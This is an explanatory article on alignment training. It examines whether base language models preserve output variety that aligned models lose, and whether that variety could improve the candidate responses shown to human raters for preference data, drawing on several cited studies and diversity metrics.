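# Base-model samples as a source of variety for preference data

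## Base models, aligned models and preference comparisons

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. Developers train a chat assistant in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model. Further training on examples of good answers, human judgments about answers, or both turns the base model into an aligned model, also called a chat or instruct model. For example, Meta made the aligned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the base model Llama-3-8B.

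An aligned model asked ten times for a coffee joke may well produce the same joke every time. A base model's ten attempts differ far more, but several of them may not be jokes. This difference matters when developers collect preference comparisons, which are human judgments of which response to a prompt is better. Much of alignment training relies on these judgments, and a model has to write the responses that people judge.

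### Continuing and answering

Nothing in pretraining marks a question as something to answer, and on web pages a question often sits in a list of other questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert also shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continued an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model built on the same base, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures: a base model repeats the question, makes up further questions,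 adds background, or answers incoherently or unhelpfully.

A few-shot prompt gets round this by making an answer the natural continuation. It contains a few worked examples of the task and then a new case with the answer missing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses translation as an example. After several English sentences, each with its French version, a model that continues the pattern will translate the next sentence. For coffee jokes, the prompt might give "tea" and "toast", each with a joke under it, then "coffee" and a blank line.

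Lin and colleagues prompted base versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b with a general preamble and as few as three examples, and the models matched or beat aligned versions on a test of 1,000 instructions. This may be partly because base and aligned models agree on most tokens. When the researchers fed the base Llama-2-7b the text that its chat version was writing, the chat version's next token was also the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions. However, that figure comes from a single most-probable response per prompt, so it is weak evidence of how widely either model's samples vary.

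Base models do respond to bare instructions to some degree, and *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) notes that a task description alone sometimes works nearly as well as examples. The examples in a few-shot prompt also strongly influence the style of what follows, an effect that Lin and colleagues point out and exploited. Three pun-based jokes in the prompt will tend to produce more puns, so base-model samples can lose some of their variety before any training.

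### The training stages

Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, usually comes first. The model still predicts the next token, but it now trains on prompts paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. The recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which Lambert treats as canonical, used about 10,000 examples for this step, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them synthetic.

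Preference training with a reward model follows. Annotators see responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. It does so through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gets a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

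where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 0.5 means that the better response wins 62% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ over the recorded choices, with $r_c$ the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. In the reinforcement learning step the language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring responses more probable.

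A reward model is only a proxy for what people like, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint can drift into strange text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model, usually the model as it stood when this step began. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

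The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that have low probability under the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to the reference model.

This penalty protects variety to some extent. The objective has a known solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so two jokes with equal scores keep whatever proportions they had in the reference model. But small differences in score become large differences in frequency. If the reference model tells two jokes equally often, their scores differ by 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, then at the optimum the model tells the better joke $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as often as the other. A score gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters splitting 62 to 38, so the model almost never tells a joke that 38% of them preferred. Real training runs stop short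 of the optimum, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect more than its size. Part of the gap may also come from typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favour the more familiar of two equally good responses, which *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a cause of lost variety.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, addresses the same optimisation problem without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the collected pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so it matters more whether the language model would ever have produced them. When a separate reward model is used, the collected responses train only the reward model, and the language model then learns from text it has just written.

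### What raters get to choose from

The candidate pool is the set of responses to one prompt from which developers draw the ones that raters see. Raters can compare only the responses they are shown, and collection interfaces usually show no more than about four.

*Verbalized Sampling* opens with an illustration in which an aligned model answers the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee" five times with the same joke, about coffee filing a police report because it got mugged. A rater shown four such responses, differing only in a comma or an emoji, will still pick one, but the choice reflects at most a preference about those details. If two candidates are identical, the reward model gives them equal scores whatever its parameters are, so the Bradley-Terry probability stays at one half and the comparison provides no training signal.

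Now suppose the pool contains four different coffee jokes: the police report, a pun on "depresso", a latte in therapy because it has too much foam, and cold brew as coffee that took a gap year. A rater who picks the gap year joke gives some information about which jokes they prefer. Picking one winner out of four also yields three comparisons, one with each loser, and each comparison now involves a difference that somebody might care about.

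The same argument carries more weight where people's values differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If the model generating the candidate replies rarely produces the religious one, the dataset will contain no comparison that could reveal the preference, no matter how many people the developers recruit. The paper compares this to offering an apple and a banana to someone who wants a mamey, and it points to survey research, where people have long worried about which answer options to offer.

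Reward models generalise, so a preference for dry humour learned from comparisons of tea jokes might carry over to jokes about coffee. But a reward model can learn this preference from the tea jokes only if at least one of them is dry. Candidates from a single model share its tendencies, so they are likely to have similar gaps across many prompts.

A reward model learns most from pools whose responses differ in substance but are close enough in quality for the choice to be in doubt. Suppose a pool holds one decent joke and three fragments of a recipe page. The rater's choice is easy and the comparison is valid, but the reward model quickly learns that recipe fragments lose. Once it scores the joke 3 points above them, it gives the joke a 95% chance of winning. The size of the update is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong outcome, so it has fallen to about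 a tenth of what it was at even odds. Base models clearly help with variety, but similarity in quality is harder to get from them.

### Measuring variety

Output diversity is how much a model's sampled responses to the same prompt differ. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

Mean pairwise embedding similarity uses an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The measure is the cosine similarity between two responses' lists, averaged over all pairs of responses (six pairs for four responses). Zhang, Yu and colleagues report one minus this average as a percentage, so an average similarity of 0.9 gives a diversity of 10%.

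A count of meaning clusters is easier to interpret. A classifier groups responses that say essentially the same thing, and the score is the number of groups. Ten responses can score from 1 to 10.

Measures of lexical overlap compare only the words in responses. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines distinct-$n$ as the number of different $n$-word sequences in a set of responses divided by the total number of such sequences. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Self-BLEU scores each response as if it were a translation and the other responses were the references. *Beyond Surface Alignment* and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) both use ROUGE-L and Self-BLEU in this way, and a lower score on either measure means more variety.

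A small example shows how these can mislead. Take three pools of four responses, every response six words long.

- Near-identical: "My coffee got mugged this morning", and the same sentence ending in "evening", "week" and "weekend".
- Different jokes: "Sad coffee has a name: depresso"; "Coffee breaks are a daily grind"; "My coffee got mugged this morning"; "Decaf coffee is a broken promise".
- Gibberish: "gravel whom seventeen lantern of Tuesday"; "beneath purple invoice quickly nor spoon"; "ankle the forty drizzle unless cabinet"; "marmalade towards eleven hinge and although".

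| Pool | Distinct-1 (higher = more varied) | Mean ROUGE-L (lower = more varied) | Meaning clusters | Clusters with an acceptable joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Different jokes | 0.79 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Gibberish | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4 | 0 |

The gibberish scores higher than the real jokes on both lexical measures. The jokes all contain the word "coffee", as the prompt asked, and this repetition lowers their scores. The cluster count also fails to penalize the gibberish if the classifier groups texts only when they mean the same thing, because no two of the nonsense strings do. Only the measure in the last column separates the pools properly. It is a simple case of quality-filtered diversity, which counts variety only among responses that pass a test of quality or correctness.

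Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, built a system that switches between a base model and its aligned counterpart in the middle of a response. A control version that switched at random did well on lexical diversity. But when they measured diversity of meaning by semantic entropy, which is based on how responses spread across clusters of meaning, the control achieved none of the best available trade-offs between diversity and quality.

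Wang and colleagues also drew ten responses per prompt from each of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using open-ended requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The base model's ten responses fell into 8.13 meaning clusters on average, and the aligned model's into 2.58. A reward model gave the base responses an average score of 1.28 and the aligned ones 7.62. These averages don't show how many of the base model's roughly eight clusters held anything a person would want to read. Base-model samples have little to offer a rater if alignment training mostly removed text nobody would want, such as recipe fragments, but they may have a lot to offer if it also removed good responses, such as good jokes.

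Developers could show raters base-model samples raw, filter them first, or have an aligned model rewrite each one to fix its faults while keeping its idea. They could also leave the base model out if a better prompt gets similar variety from the aligned model. Most of the relevant experiments are about decoding methods or synthetic training data, and few involve showing base-model text to human raters, so their results may not apply to preference collection.

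## The view that alignment discards variety that base models still have

A base model learns from text by millions of people, who tell different jokes and hold different opinions. On one view, its samples still reflect much of that range, and alignment training removes good answers along with bad ones. If so, a developer who draws every candidate response for preference data from an aligned model misses some good answers.

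Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, made an early version of this case by generating 100 customer personas with the base Llama-2-7B and 100 with its chat version. Each persona had a name, an age, a nationality and a review of a coffee machine, and the chat model's customers resembled one another much more. Mohammadi also collected 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was" from each model, and the chat model's fell into tight clusters. When he altered one of its responses partway through, it returned to the usual text, a pattern he compared to the attractor states of physical systems. The study compared one pair of small models that developers have long since replaced, so the case now rests on later measurements.

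### When every answer is equally good

When a base model gives more varied answers than an aligned model, the extra answers may be bad ones. A prompt that asks for a random integer from 0 to 10 avoids this problem, because all eleven answers are equally good. If a model gives one of them far more often than the others, it can't be because the others are worse.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, gave this task to the Llama-3.1 base model and four aligned versions of it, each in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter sizes. Tülu-SFT had supervised fine-tuning, Tülu-DPO had direct preference optimization, and Tülu-Full had both plus reinforcement learning. The fourth, Llama-Instruct, was Meta's own aligned release. West and Potts gave each model a one-line instruction with no examples and sampled until they had 1,500 valid numbers. Only a small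 fraction of any model's outputs, including the base model's, failed to follow the instruction.

All the aligned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct produced it most of the time. People asked for a random number also tend to say 7. The base models' answers were much closer to even, though 7 was their most common answer too. To measure the unevenness, West and Potts used the chi-squared statistic,

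$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=0}^{10} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i},$$

where $O_i$ is how often the number $i$ came up and $E_i$ is how often it would come up in a perfectly even split, here about 136 times. The aligned models scored roughly ten times as high as the base models, or worse. A tenfold score doesn't mean ten times as many 7s, however. A model that answered 7 a fifth of the time and split the rest evenly would score 216, and one that answered 7 half the time would score about 3,040.

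The base model's mild bias therefore seems to become a strong one during alignment. Preference training alone can't explain this, because Tülu-SFT had none and still favoured 7, although less than the other aligned models did. Imitating example answers appears to be enough to start the narrowing. The 70B version of every model, including the base model, spread its answers less evenly than the 8B version.

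The results were more mixed when West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a single response. At 8B, the base model's numbers were still the most evenly distributed, with a chi-squared value of 13.9, compared with 52.3 to 129.1 for the aligned models. At 70B, all three Tülu versions were more even (18.3 to 22.9) than the base model (29.2), and only Llama-Instruct was less even (43.6).

Part of the explanation is that the aligned models avoided repeating themselves. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, like those from an ordinary random number generator. Every aligned model's sequences most often had none. So an aligned model varies its answers when its earlier ones are in the context, but defaults to 7 when each answer is sampled separately. Developers usually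 sample candidate responses separately, which is the setting where the aligned models did worst.

The base model also did better than every aligned version, at both sizes, in rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against an opponent that had access to the model's move probabilities. In a small poetry contest, its poems were the most original but not the most pleasant.

The experiment with random integers matters because it separates variety from quality. It shows that alignment can narrow a model's answers even when there is nothing wrong with the ones it loses. It doesn't establish whether good jokes disappear in the same way, since jokes do differ in quality.

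### Emails, maths problems and chat requests

In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) compared base and aligned models on longer texts. They wanted to produce synthetic training data, not candidates for raters. They gave Llama-3.1-70B and its instruct version three examples of each kind of item, generated 500 or 1,000 new items per model, and measured the average embedding similarity between pairs of items.

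| Items generated | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and legitimate emails | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.162 | 0.256 |
| School maths problems, modelled on the GSM8K test | 0.313 | 0.421 |
| Coding questions, modelled on LiveCodeBench | 0.468 | 0.389 |

Lower similarity means more variety, so the base model was more varied on three of the four, even though it was sampled at a lower temperature, which tends to reduce variety. Temperature divides a model's raw score for each possible next token before sampling, so a higher value makes unlikely tokens more likely. Zhu and colleagues sampled the base model at 0.7 and the instruct model at 1.0, the highest value at which they found the instruct model's output still coherent.

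The newsgroup posts show the difference in variety more clearly than a 0.1 gap in similarity does, because each model also chose which of 20 discussion groups its post belonged to. In 500 posts, the base model covered every group except one on religion. The instruct model covered 14 groups according to the paper's text, or 12 (60%) according to a figure caption. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the missing groups, since a group that made up just 1% of the instruct model's output would have had a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 500 posts. A developer sampling four candidates from the instruct model would almost never see one of the missing groups. The religious reply to a grieving user could go missing in the same way, though Zhu and colleagues did not test replies of that kind.

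On the coding questions the result was reversed because the base model kept copying phrases from the three examples in its prompt, a drawback of few-shot prompting described earlier. The copying also distorted the measure of quality. Zhu and colleagues mixed each generated item with three real ones and asked GPT-4o, an aligned model from OpenAI, to pick out the worst. The instruct model's items usually passed as real more often than the base model's, but on the coding questions the copied phrases made the base model's items more convincing. A developer who checked only whether base-model samples looked realistic could therefore select the ones with the least new content.

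Embedding similarity has a weakness too, since it can fall when only superficial details change. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a different persona for each maths problem, average similarity fell to 0.308, slightly below the base model's 0.313. They concluded that the personas had mostly changed the stories around the problems rather than the mathematics. Some of the base model's variety could be just as superficial.

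The base model's variety did have some practical value, though. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the maths problems from each source. It solved 22.5% of 500 test problems after training on the base model's data and 17.8% after training on the instruct model's. The margin is fairly small for a test of that size, but it favours the base model even though its problems were of lower quality. This is evidence about teaching a model to solve problems, where a flawed example can still be useful, whereas a flawed response may simply lose in a preference comparison.

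The Llama-3-8B comparison by Wang and colleagues is closer to preference collection because its prompts came from real chatbot users. Grouped by meaning, the base model's responses formed about three times as many clusters as the aligned model's, but they also earned much lower rewards. The comparison is therefore much better evidence that alignment removes variety than that the lost variety was good.

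### How variety changes through training

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a fall in the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Raising $e$ to the power $H$ gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same entropy, which is easier to picture. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured an average entropy of 1.175 for a base model, 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. That is like having 3.2 equally likely options for each token, then 2.9, then 2.2. The reduction looks modest for a single token, but it applies all the way through a response.

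In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) tracked the variety of whole responses through the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. They drew ten responses per prompt from the base model and from the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

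Their measure uses a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, as a scorer. The scorer reads the ten responses one after another, and the measure records how hard the last one is to predict once the scorer has read the other nine. If all ten are the same joke, the tenth is very easy to predict. Random characters would also be hard to predict, so the measure includes a penalty for text that the scorer finds implausible. The formula is

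$$D = C \times a_n, \qquad C = 2^{-\bar{h}},$$

where $a_n$ is the number of bits per byte needed to encode the last response given the others, and $\bar{h}$ is the average number of bits per byte needed to encode each response given only the prompt. Suppose ten different jokes each take 1 bit per byte alone and the last still takes 0.9 after the others. The score is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. If the last takes only 0.02 because the jokes are identical, the score is 0.01. Random text at 6 bits per byte scores about 0.09, because $C$ falls to $2^{-6}$.

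On 150 general instructions, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.481 as a base model, 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 at the end of training. On 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers, the scores were 0.481, 0.369, 0.312 and 0.303. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the total fall on the first set and slightly under two thirds on the second. Khoriaty and colleagues report that a lexical measure and an embedding measure also showed a loss of variety.

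There are two reasons for caution about that first large drop. The base model received each prompt as plain text, while the later versions received it in their chat format, so the drop coincides with the point at which the model starts reliably answering prompts. The scorer is also a base model, so it rates text as plausible if it might well come next, and a list of further questions can meet that standard. The penalty for implausible text removes gibberish, but it can leave in fluent text that doesn't answer the prompt. It doesn't always catch incoherence either. In a test on artificial examples, a set of scrambled responses built on a few templates scored 0.29, above a coherent set at 0.19.

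Liu, an independent researcher, compared base and aligned models from several families on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The two versions differed most for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Over 200 questions, ten answers to the same question fell into an average of 9.26 clusters for the base model and 3.58 for the aligned model. All ten of the aligned model's answers fell into one cluster on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

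Unlike Wang and colleagues, who clustered answers by meaning, Liu put two answers together if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The same answer in different words could therefore count as two, and so could two pieces of nonsense, though Liu looked through the base model's answers and judged them factually meaningful. Even so, variety on a factual question is not always desirable. In Liu's example of a single repeated answer, the aligned model was asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds and replied every time that they pass through harmlessly, and most raters would have no use for an alternative.

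The number of clusters also depends heavily on the length of the answers. With answers capped at 40 tokens, Qwen3-14B's aligned version averaged 3.02 clusters on a set of 50 questions. When Liu raised the cap to 200 tokens, the average rose to 8.30. Some of this increase is an artefact, because longer answers share a smaller proportion of their character pairs even when they make the same point. Still, the gap between 9.26 and 3.58 holds for very short answers, and a gap that large is unlikely between longer answers on the same measure.

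The other families show that the size of the loss depends on how developers align the model. The table compares Liu's results with those for OLMo-2-7B. Zephyr is a chat model built on Mistral-7B, and the Tülu 3 model here is built on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model family | Measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, general instructions | Score of Khoriaty and colleagues | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.281 |
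| Qwen3-14B | Character clusters in ten answers | 9.26 | not released | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr | Character clusters in ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Tülu 3 | Character clusters in ten answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Zephyr lost about as much variety in supervised fine-tuning as in DPO, while Tülu 3 ended with almost the same variety it started with. Liu attributes the most extreme cases, where every answer to a question falls into one cluster, to DPO, but these were rare, occurring on 4% of questions for Zephyr and 0.5% for Tülu 3. The results differ on which stage removes the most variety, but they all show some loss from supervised fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the loss just by collecting candidates before preference training begins.

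The Tülu 3 result seems to conflict with the random-number experiment, where models aligned with the same recipe strongly favoured 7. The difference between the tasks may explain this. An answer of a sentence or two can be reworded without changing its content, and a character-based count treats the rewording as variety, whereas a single number can't be reworded. The random-number result is more worrying for candidate pools, because raters gain little from choosing between paraphrases.

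Raising the temperature reduces the problem but doesn't fully solve it. Liu sampled five answers to each of 50 questions at several temperatures. The share of questions whose five answers all fell into one cluster dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5, a setting high enough to risk damaging the text.

### What the available base models can show

Every comparison here needs a base model and an aligned model made from it, and outside researchers can get both only when a developer releases them. Few developers release the base versions of their most capable models. The pairs above are all open-weight models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues include GPT-4o, but only as an aligned model, without its base version. Open releases can also be incomplete. Alibaba published no version of Qwen3-14B from between the two stages, so Liu couldn't tell which stage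 caused the model's unusually large loss.

The loss of variety differs so much between alignment recipes that we can't infer a closed model's loss from results on open models. On the same test, Qwen3-14B lost most of its clusters and Tülu 3 lost almost none, and a closed model could fall anywhere in that range. Developers of closed models have their own base models and could run the test in an afternoon, so the gap is mainly in the public evidence.

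Base models may not preserve the full variety of human writing either. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave models from three open families, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, the opening words of short passages from their training data. They then compared the variety of each model's continuations with that of the originals. Their main measure estimates the effective number of distinguishable continuations, after allowing for variety in the openings.

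| Model family | Training text | Model, sampling from its full probabilities | Model, always taking the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 179.4 |

The models were less varied than their training text in every case. Alignment can't be responsible for this in Pythia and GPT-Neo, because their developers released them only as pretrained models. OLMo is weaker evidence that something other than alignment is the cause, because it comes in both base and aligned versions, although the task was continuing raw text, which suggests the base version was used.

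With ordinary sampling, the shortfall was 8% for Pythia and GPT-Neo and 12% for OLMo. It grew to about a third when the model always chose the most likely token, so a careless choice of sampling method can lose more variety than pretraining did. Most of the models had only about a billion parameters, and the continuations in the table were two to four tokens long. But Wu and Farnia also found a gap in continuations of up to 64 tokens and in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Base-model samples can add variety to a candidate pool, but some of what people write will still be rarer there than in the model's training text.

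## The view that much of the lost variety was poor output

Wang and colleagues found roughly eight clusters of meaning in the base Llama-3-8B's responses and between two and three in the aligned version's. Perhaps only three of the base model's clusters held a usable answer, in which case the aligned version lost almost nothing that a rater would want to see.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that alignment generally removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers and gathers into one long answer the useful points that a base model spreads over several short ones. Both changes make a model's samples more alike, but neither necessarily loses useful content.

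### Several answers gathered into one

Suppose someone asks a base model five times whether remote work makes people more productive. It answers yes in three samples, no in one, and outputs a block of code in the other. An aligned model might give nearly the same answer all five times, but that answer could set out both sides. Lake and colleagues describe the difference with two terms from a framework by Sorensen and colleagues. A model shows distributional pluralism if a range of views appears across its samples, and Overton pluralism if a range of reasonable views appears within each response. Any measure that compares samples will miss the second kind, because it will count five identical two-sided answers as having no variety.

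They tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters in three setups: the base model given only the question, the base model given the preamble and three examples that Lin and colleagues designed, and Meta's chat model. They used two sets of questions. ConflictingQA has 434 short questions on controversial topics that can be answered yes or no, and LIMA-OE has 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, that the researchers picked from a larger collection. They drew five responses to each question. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured overlap as the number of word stems two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either.

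| Questions | Version of Llama 2 | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Overlap between samples | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| ConflictingQA | Base with examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
| ConflictingQA | Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |
| LIMA-OE | Base | 3.08 | 0.11 | 149 |
| LIMA-OE | Base with examples | 4.34 | 0.24 | 261 |
| LIMA-OE | Chat | 4.94 | 0.34 | 552 |

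The samples became more alike as they became longer and more helpful. This is consistent with the view that much of the lost variety was poor output, but it would also happen if alignment removed good and bad answers together. To check whether good answers had been lost, the researchers compared each chat response with five base-model responses to the same question and had GPT-4 rate how fully the chat response covered the content of each one. If alignment had removed useful material, some base responses should be helpful but poorly covered. On LIMA-OE, the poorly covered responses were mostly unhelpful.

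This is the most direct evidence for the view, though the test could have missed some losses. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unusual answers rarer. GPT-4 also supplied both ratings, and it judged how well each response dealt with a question, not whether someone might have preferred that response to the chat model's.

The clustering is clearer in the responses to controversial questions. When GPT-4 sorted these by stance, most of the base model's responses said yes or no. The chat model's responses shifted strongly towards presenting both sides, and its five samples agreed with one another much more often.

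Combining several views in one answer is probably an improvement for a person who reads only that answer. It is less useful for preference comparisons, because a rater who sees four two-sided answers can't show which side they find more convincing. A grieving user who wants a religious reply may get one that mentions faith in one sentence out of ten, and choosing it over three similar replies gives little information about that preference. Many creative prompts don't allow answers to be combined. One joke about coffee can't include several others, and a short story usually has one ending. For these prompts, the argument depends on its other claim, that the missing answers were bad.

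Response length also complicates the comparison. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) measures the uncertainty of a whole response by adding up the entropy at every token, including the choice of when to stop. By this measure, a model with lower entropy per token can have a wider range of possible responses if its responses are longer. An entropy of 1.0 per token over 50 tokens gives a total of 50, while 0.7 over 200 tokens gives 140. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning still reduced total uncertainty in general, so length doesn't account for the loss. But the fine-tuned models' longer responses tended to stay informative, while the base models' longer responses tended to become more predictable. Entropy per token was also almost three times as strongly related to variety of meaning after fine-tuning, so some of a base model's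 extra uncertainty seems to come from differences that don't change what a response means.

### Getting a base model to write the aligned answer

Lake and colleagues also asked whether alignment adds anything that a base model couldn't already write. They gave the base model increasingly helpful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and measured how much the closest of the five overlapped with the chat model's answer. On ConflictingQA, the overlap was 0.11 with the bare question, 0.24 with the examples from Lin and colleagues, and 0.27 with the chat model's answers to similar questions. It was highest, at 0.31, when the prompt included GPT-4's summary of the chat model's answer to the same question. Two responses from the chat model overlap by 0.36 on average. On LIMA-OE, the overlap was 0.33 with the summary prompt and 0.34 between two chat model responses.

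They conclude that alignment selects a useful part of what the base model can already do and doesn't extend it. However, the summary specified what the base model should write about. The comparison is also between the best of five base responses and an average pair of chat responses, and the average base response with a summary scored only 0.25 on ConflictingQA. A base model can therefore produce something close to the aligned answer when the prompt outlines it, but this is little evidence of how often such an answer would appear in ordinary sampling, which determines the candidate pool.

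The experiment also tests only whether the aligned model's answers fall within the base model's range. This could be true even if the base model had many other good answers that the aligned model never gives. Only the coverage test provides evidence about that possibility, and it used 7-billion-parameter models and questions in English.

### Counting only the acceptable answers

A measure of variety that leaves out bad answers would compare the models more directly. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call theirs effective semantic diversity, which is a form of quality-filtered diversity. For $K$ outputs $g_1, \dots, g_K$ from the same prompt, it is

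$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big|\{\,S(g_k) : V(g_k) = 1\,\}\big|}{K},$$

where $V(g_k)$ is 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 otherwise, and $S(g_k)$ is its meaning. In words, it is the number of different acceptable outputs divided by the number of attempts.

It is difficult to decide which outputs are acceptable and which are different from each other, but computer programs can be judged objectively on both. The researchers took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the task from each, leaving only a description of the input. For each prompt, a model wrote 32 functions, which could do anything with that input. A program counted as acceptable if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same output on every test input.

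On this measure every kind of aligned model did better than its base model. The gaps were large, between 1.1 and 1.5 standard deviations for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, while DPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning was too small to be statistically reliable. An embedding measure that ignored whether the programs worked gave the opposite ranking, with base models well ahead of preference-tuned ones.

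The preference-tuned models got this result because many more of their programs worked. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at working programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than fine-tuned ones. Suppose two models write 32 programs each. The first writes 8 that work, of which 7 are different, and the second writes 16 that work, of which 10 are different. The second scores higher, 10/32 against 7/32, even though 6 of its 16 working programs are duplicates, compared with 1 of 8 for the first.

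The paper also defines a version that compares outputs in pairs, which needs care with code because it treats a working program and a broken one as different. Sixteen copies of one working program plus sixteen broken programs would score 0.52 on the pairwise version but 0.03 on the simple count, which the researchers used for most of their code experiments.

Stories have no test inputs, so for 100 creative writing prompts the researchers relied on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score quality and similarity. Each pair of stories received the score

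$$d(g_i, g_j) = V(g_i)\, V(g_j)\, \big(1 - \text{Sim}(g_i, g_j)\big),$$

with quality $V$ and similarity $\text{Sim}$ both between 0 and 1. Their statistical comparisons put reinforcement learning first, then DPO, then supervised fine-tuning, with base models last. The individual scores are less tidy. These are the results for Llama 3.1 and the aligned models built on it, when the prompt contained no examples, with every score multiplied by 100.

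| Version | Quality, 8B | Unfiltered diversity, 8B | Effective diversity, 8B | Quality, 70B | Unfiltered diversity, 70B | Effective diversity, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
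| Meta's Llama-3.1-Instruct | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 |

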